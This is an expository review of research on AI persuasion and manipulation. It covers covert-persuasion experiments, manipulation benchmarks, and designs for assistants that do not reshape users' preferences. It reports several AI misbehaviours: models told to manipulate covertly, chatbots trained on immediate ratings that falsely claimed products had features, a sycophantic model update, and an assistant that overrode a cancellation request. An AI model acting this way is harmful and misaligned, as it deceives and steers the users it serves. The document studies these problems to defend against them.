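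Language models can be persuasive even when they aren't arguing for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

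### When the AI hides its aim

The experiments above mostly involve open disagreement, but the worry about assistants is that they may steer people during ordinary help. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of this second group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

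| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

This experiment is the most realistic of the persuasion experiments, and it suggests that covert political persuasion by a chatbot is weak. Velez and colleagues argue that earlier experiments overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. But the open conversation was both undisguised and certain to cover the policy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two differences. A 1-point shift could also matter on a large scale, since among 100 million users it would mean a million people giving a different answer. The chatbot in this experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so the changes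 partly canceled out, which wouldn't happen if a company pushed everyone the same way.

The result may not carry over to personal advice. People rarely ask an assistant about a particular economic policy, but someone who asks whether to invest or see a doctor raises the relevant topic immediately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on finance, health and public policy with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favored one side.

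The model changed both beliefs and behavior, such as willingness to commit money, but the results differed between subjects and countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success. The experiment on everyday advice by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this. They also cite a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues, in which a hidden incentive was nearly as effective alone as with explicit psychological tactics.

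Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do may make it less persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people saw a card before the chat that revealed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the 60 policy issues, while a simpler label had little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably make the AI less persuasive. The study's estimates are compatible with a reduction of up to 6 points, though, so the two studies may not conflict. Seeing the instructions may also put people on guard more than a general warning does.

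*Just the Facts* also tested a model that was not instructed to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points, about as much as the persuasive version. A test for hidden aims would therefore miss some large changes in belief, though people may welcome those changes.

### Benchmarks of manipulation over several turns

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks in which one language model plays the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. Each conversation lasted four turns. GPT-4o played the user, and a judge, also GPT-4o, scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

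Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points for manipulation, and they were among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, so capability doesn't seem to make manipulation unavoidable. The most common strategies included excessive praise and subtle deception. None of the models flatly denied established facts, a behavior that safety training probably discourages strongly.

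In each scenario, the assistant had private instructions to pursue an objective, so the scores don't measure how these assistants normally behave. Changing the instructions changed DeepSeek-V3.2's results considerably.

A bigger difficulty is that the user is simulated. In CogManip, stronger manipulation went with weaker resistance from the user, with a correlation of −0.89. Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found no such reliable link in real people. The correlation is high partly because each data point averages 200 conversations. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, may also give in to the same tactics that it recognizes as manipulative when judging. The benchmark can show which models will use such tactics under pressure, but testing whether the tactics work requires human participants.

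Models can't yet accurately predict how much those people's beliefs change. When Shen and colleagues asked leading models to predict how far each person's belief had moved, the predictions correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for at most a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. An assistant that used such a model to plan around a user's beliefs would often overestimate or underestimate its own influence.

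### Influence in everyday use

An assistant seems to have much less effect on political opinions when nobody has told it to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), talking to a model about a political issue changed people's views when the model was told to argue for a side. Without that instruction, the conversations had no detectable effect, and the study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

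Political campaigns haven't clearly benefited from AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one US campaign targeted with chatbot text messages replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will decide elections, but it offers less reassurance about assistants, because their users start the conversation and often want advice.

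The best data on such use comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of these cases daily. Problems were more common in personal subjects such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked the assistant to write romantic messages, which they apparently sent unchanged. Others acted on conspiracy theories the assistant had confirmed, or regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me."

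The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone does afterward or would have done without the assistant. For example, a person who leaves a conversation with a false belief may have held it beforehand. Moderate and severe risks became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

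An assistant can also affect what people do without changing their minds, by doing something other than what they asked. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment with 360 people in which some asked for a cancellation letter and got one that only suspended the arrangement, based on what the assistant had inferred from earlier conversation. Of the people who received this substitute, 75% sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the request, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did what they had asked. Yang also collected public complaints about assistants that questioned or altered requests because of earlier conversations, though these can't show how often it happens.

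Deployed assistants affect what some users do, and at least one became more flattering after a change in training. Nobody has shown how much of assistants' everyday influence comes from training that rewards it. Companies could find out by randomly giving some users a version trained without user ratings and others the usual version. Months later, independent researchers would compare the two groups' decisions and false beliefs, and ask whether people approved of the assistant's effect on them. Companies already run randomized trials to see which version people like, so this study would mainly need a longer follow-up and different questions.

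## How an assistant should model the people it affects

Alice asked her assistant to help her eat well and to turn down any later request for junk food. A month later, she asks it to order a burger. She may have thought it over and changed her mind, or she may just be hungry. The assistant may also have spent the month telling her not to worry about her diet, which is the possibility its designers can do the most to prevent.

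Suppose Alice says early on that she is anxious about her health. The assistant can send her a meal plan, which she rates 7 out of 10, or soothe her, which she rates 6. When she later asks for a burger, she rates a refusal 2. If the assistant orders the burger, she rates that 9 if it soothed her earlier and 5 if she is still worried. An assistant that maximizes its total rating soothes her and orders the burger, for 15 points. Sending the meal plan and then ordering the burger would earn 12. Six proposed designs would treat her differently.

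| Design | When Alice is anxious | When she asks for the burger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only the current reply | Sends the meal plan | Orders it |
| Remove reward that flows through changes in her | Sends the meal plan | Orders it |
| Penalize shifts in her preferences | Sends the meal plan | Refuses |
| Collect ratings after the consequences | Sends the meal plan if the ratings come late enough | Depends on when she rates it |
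| Preserve her ability to act | Sets out her options | Orders it, or offers it among other choices |
| Learn her goals as a partner | Sends the meal plan, or asks what would help | Asks whether she has changed her mind |

### Removing the reward for changing her

The simplest remedy is to score each reply alone. The meal plan then wins by 7 to 6, because the assistant gains nothing from making Alice easier to please later. The best evidence for this remedy is a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A recommender that planned ahead pushed users' preferences toward one spot, and a recommender that considered only the next click pushed them the same way, but much less.

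Like the simulated therapy chatbot, this assistant would still do harm if a soothing reply pleased Alice immediately, for example if she rated it 8. Because the assistant looks only one reply ahead, it also has no reason to build a habit over a month, which is what Alice asked it to do.

#### Cutting one path to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the machine plan ahead but remove the reward it would get by changing the person. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part $s$ and a "delicate" part $z$, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. For Alice, $s$ includes her groceries and her budget, and $z$ includes her worries and tastes. The assistant scores an action $a$ as

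$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\big(s_t^{a},\, z_t^{\bar a}\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_t^{a}$ is how the ordinary part develops after action $a$, and $z_t^{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action $\bar a$, such as saying nothing about her worries. The score for soothing therefore uses the 5 that a worried Alice would give the burger, not the 9. Soothing scores 11 and the meal plan scores 12, so the assistant sends the plan.

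In their simplest test, a robot fetches ice cream. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary planner pushes them in. The path-specific robot scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. But if it knocks the person in by accident, it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, since a robot should respond to changes it didn't intend. In Alice's case, it means an assistant that soothed her by mistake would then benefit from the result.

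Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the person's state is "stable," meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. The state of a person who confides mainly in one assistant may be less stable.

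Another objection in Alice's case is that this design gives the assistant no credit for changing her habits, even though the meal plan helps her mostly in that way and she asked for that kind of change.

#### Comparing her with who she would have been

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalize change directly. They train a network on past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, then score each recommendation three times:

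$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}})$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's current preferences, $u_0$ their initial preferences, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ the preferences they would have developed "naturally." The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. The researchers define natural preferences as those the user would develop under random recommendations. The table gives total scores in their simulation, in which some preferences made users more predictable and so easier to please.

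| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered the score by current preferences by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. In practice, a company would have to use the learned network in place of real users' preferences. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this, the network ranked the recommenders correctly. Its total score for the penalized recommender was nearly right, but it gave the unpenalized one 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. The network was therefore least reliable for the system that changed people most. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation.

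With equal weights, this assistant refuses the burger. Suppose the hungry Alice rates ordering it 5 and refusing 2, while the Alice who made the original request would rate ordering 0 and refusing 8. Suppose also that without an assistant, Alice would have drifted back to fast food and would give the same ratings as the hungry Alice. Ordering then scores 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 and refusing scores 2 + 8 + 2 = 12. The method also needs a different baseline for conversations, because random replies to a worried person make no sense.

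### Asking her after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps human ratings but collects them later. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what results, and an evaluator sees the outcome before rating the advice. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its score by making the user too hopeful, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the user believes about it.

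Their main test is a shop with a chatbot. The customer needs some feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim the feature was there when it wasn't. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of the chatbot, and told buyers afterward whether the product met their needs.

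| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only on-the-spot ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two. This evidence is stronger than what most of the other designs provide because real people made the choices, though they picked from prewritten questions and spent no money of their own.

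The method works here because the researchers assigned each shopper a requirement that the chatbot couldn't change. Liang and colleagues also treat the user's preferences as fixed in their mathematics, but Alice's preferences change. After a month of soothing, she is content with the burger even when she rates it the next morning, so hindsight has the same flaw as judging by final preferences. Showing her the results of a blood test before she rates the soothing would help if she still cares about her health. But the consequences of a diet can take years to appear, so a simulation would have to predict that far ahead with rough accuracy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages may need a more adaptive simulation than theirs.

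### Leaving the choice to her

An assistant could also try to widen what Alice can do, without working out what she wants. Researchers call this empowerment and measure it by how much a person's action tells you about what happens next:

$$I(a_H;\, s' \mid s)$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's action, $s$ the current state, $s'$ a later one, and $I$ the mutual information used earlier to measure how much one vehicle matters to another. If Alice can get any of four dinners and is equally likely to pick each, her choice carries 2 bits of information about which one arrives, but it carries none if nothing she does changes what arrives.

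*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programming. The assistant learns from finished programs. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of code is, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

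In a study with 18 programmers, 14 said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version of the same model that gave short suggestions. The assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study covered two programming problems, and the difference in how relevant people found the suggestions could be due to chance.

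*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests something similar in conversation. In one part, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without giving the answer away. Such an assistant might teach Alice to plan her own meals.

Maximizing empowerment can conflict with Alice's request to refuse junk food. Removing fast food from a menu of four dinners cuts her choice from 2 bits to 1.58, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment over a single evening would put it back, even though she wanted fewer options. Over many years, the assistant might leave it off, because poor health would also limit her. The designer has to choose how far ahead the assistant looks.

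Completing predictable actions for people has its own risk. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take actions that the person would predictably have taken. If Alice has ordered a burger every Friday for a year, the predictable action is to order another.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that empowers a single user can reduce what bystanders are able to do. If Alice shares a kitchen and a food budget with her family, giving her more control may leave them with less. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes adding up power fairly across many people and over time. That calculation requires a model of how people behave given their goals, so it loses part of empowerment's original appeal, which was that it didn't need such a model.

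### Treating her as a partner with unknown goals

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case in which the person's range of control stands in for the unknown reward.

Dragan argues for the same starting point in robotics. People are bad at writing down what they want, so a robot should treat their orders, and even its own programmed reward function, as evidence about the true goal. Dragan reports a proof that a robot that does this has an incentive to accept human oversight, because an order to stop is information about what the person wants.

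Suppose Alice's first request leaves the assistant 80% sure that she puts her health first. People who do still ask for a burger on 20% of evenings, and people who don't ask on 60%. After her request, the chance that she still puts health first is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

Suppose ordering is worth +10 if she has changed her mind and −10 if she hasn't, and refusing is worth 0. With about a 43% chance that she has changed her mind, ordering has an expected value of about −1.4. If asking her reveals the answer but subtracts 1 because it annoys her, asking has an expected value of about +3.3. The assistant therefore asks, for the same reason that the merging car edged forward.

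This is the most natural of the six answers, but its main assumption fails in the case that matters most. The standard game gives the person one fixed goal, but the assistant in this story can change that goal. After the assistant has soothed Alice for a month, she will sincerely say she has changed her mind, and the assistant would count its own influence as something it had learned about her. The assistant also needs a basis for the 20% and 60% figures. If it modeled people as always acting on their real goals, it would mistake one hungry evening for a change of mind.

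The theory is more developed than the evidence for it. Dragan's supporting work mostly involves robots and small tasks, where a person's goal rarely changes halfway through.

### Foreseeing an effect and choosing one

Most of these designs need a prediction of what Alice would do or become. Without one, an assistant can't tell that soothing her will end her diet, but it could also use the prediction to look for the sentence that would end it soonest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that leaving out a model of the person does more harm than good, because the effects occur anyway and nobody can notice them. They compare it to seeking fairness by hiding people's race or sex from an algorithm.

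We think they are right, but it matters what the designer does with the prediction. Let $q(y)$ be how well a reply $y$ does what Alice asked, $\hat V(y)$ the future ratings the model predicts after the reply has changed her, and $\hat D(y)$ the harm it predicts. An assistant can use its human model in either of these ways:

$$\max_y\; q(y) + \hat V(y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_y\; q(y) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \hat D(y) \le \varepsilon$$

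In the version on the left, the assistant aims to make Alice more pliable because that raises the score. In the version on the right, it may predict that a reply will make her easier to please, but it can use that prediction only to rule the reply out.

In practice the distinction is less clear, because a planner can also exploit errors in the harm forecast. Suppose the model misses 1% of harmful replies, and its misses are independent. If the assistant considers 200 harmful replies that would otherwise score well, there is an 87% chance that the model misses at least one. The judge that Williams and colleagues used failed in a similar way.

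Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use one learned model for two jobs. They use it to forecast how a recommender would change people before anyone deploys it, and then to simulate users while training the next recommender. Forecasting is much less risky, because the recommender has no chance to learn the model's blind spots. This is a reason to use the model only for forecasting where possible.

Completely banning an assistant from choosing its effects on people would go too far, though. Alice asked for help changing her habits, and a good assistant would use what it knows about her to help. It could fairly steer her toward a goal she had named in advance, by means she knows about, and use its model of her only to predict its other effects on her. This rule would be harder to apply to people who never named a goal.

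### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about influence. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, but it doesn't want Claude to optimize for engagement. It also tells Claude to treat influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

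OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on hidden aims. It bars models from steering users toward an agenda of the models' own, whether by manipulation, concealing facts or selective emphasis. It also tells models not to be sycophantic, and in October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against encouraging users to isolate themselves or rely emotionally on the assistant.

Both companies' rules forbid deliberately soothing Alice to raise a rating. The rules are less helpful when an assistant soothes her because training made it that way. Such an assistant may have no agenda to report and nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Anthropic's standard of endorsement on reflection also has the weakness described earlier, since the soothed Alice endorses what happened. In the burger case, OpenAI's rules normally let a user's later instruction replace an earlier one. But Alice's first instruction was about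 her later ones, so the assistant would have to judge which one she meant it to follow.

Written rules can also conflict with what training rewards. In February 2025, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic, but two months later it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### Telling people about the tactics

If designers can't remove manipulation, an interface might point it out. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half the participants saw only the chat. The others got a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure, and participants could click to see the phrase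 that applied it, how it might influence them and the aim it might serve.

Without the tags, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. With the tags, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The tags lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. About 40% of their messages still showed no resistance. People mostly argued with the advice itself, and fewer than one message in 20 questioned the chatbot's motives.

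The difficulty is that the tags displayed tactics the researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose before writing each reply. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. A company could expose its own system's plans in the same way, but an assistant that learned from Alice's ratings to soothe her has no such plan to expose. Williams and colleagues found that such an assistant's private reasoning may not reveal the tactic either.

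The study also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People who see a warning may discount everything that follows, which would look like protection in this study because all the advice had a harmful aim. A useful next test would put the same interface on an ordinary assistant, with the detector's false alarms left in, and measure how much good advice people reject. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs in a single session, so it is unclear whether people would keep reading the tags after a month.

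### What carries over from robots

People respond to what an assistant does, just as they respond to a robot. A forecast of what Alice will do that ignores the assistant's own replies will be wrong, just as a self-driving car's forecast of another driver is wrong if it ignores the car's own movements.

The work on short-sighted people also applies to assistants. Dragan's robot held out a mug so that the most comfortable grip for taking it also worked for putting it on the shelf. Similarly, an assistant could offer to order Alice's groceries on Sunday afternoon, when she isn't hungry, so that the easy dinner on Friday is also one she wanted. It should tell her that it is doing this. An assistant should also notice when its model of a person stops fitting. If Alice suddenly wants fast food every night, the assistant shouldn't dismiss the change as random error, because its model may be missing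 something, such as a lost job or a bad month.

Safety backups that plan for everything a person might do work poorly for assistants. A car can compute everywhere a pedestrian could be in four seconds because people have a top speed, but we know of no similar limit on how a person's beliefs can change. An assistant that guarded against every way a user might interpret a sentence would have to say nothing, which would also affect the user.

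It is also harder to tell whether an assistant has done harm than it is in the merge. The driver who yields loses 1 and would give the same figure before or after yielding, and a crash is obvious within seconds. But Alice's assistant can change how she judges the outcome, and the damage to her health may not show for years.

Replanning also fails to correct for the assistant's own influence on what a person wants. It worked well in Dragan's route-planning experiment because the person's destination didn't depend on the robot. But an assistant that keeps updating to Alice's latest wishes will act on wishes it has shaped. It needs to check its plans against something it hasn't influenced, and the best candidate is the request she made before it started.
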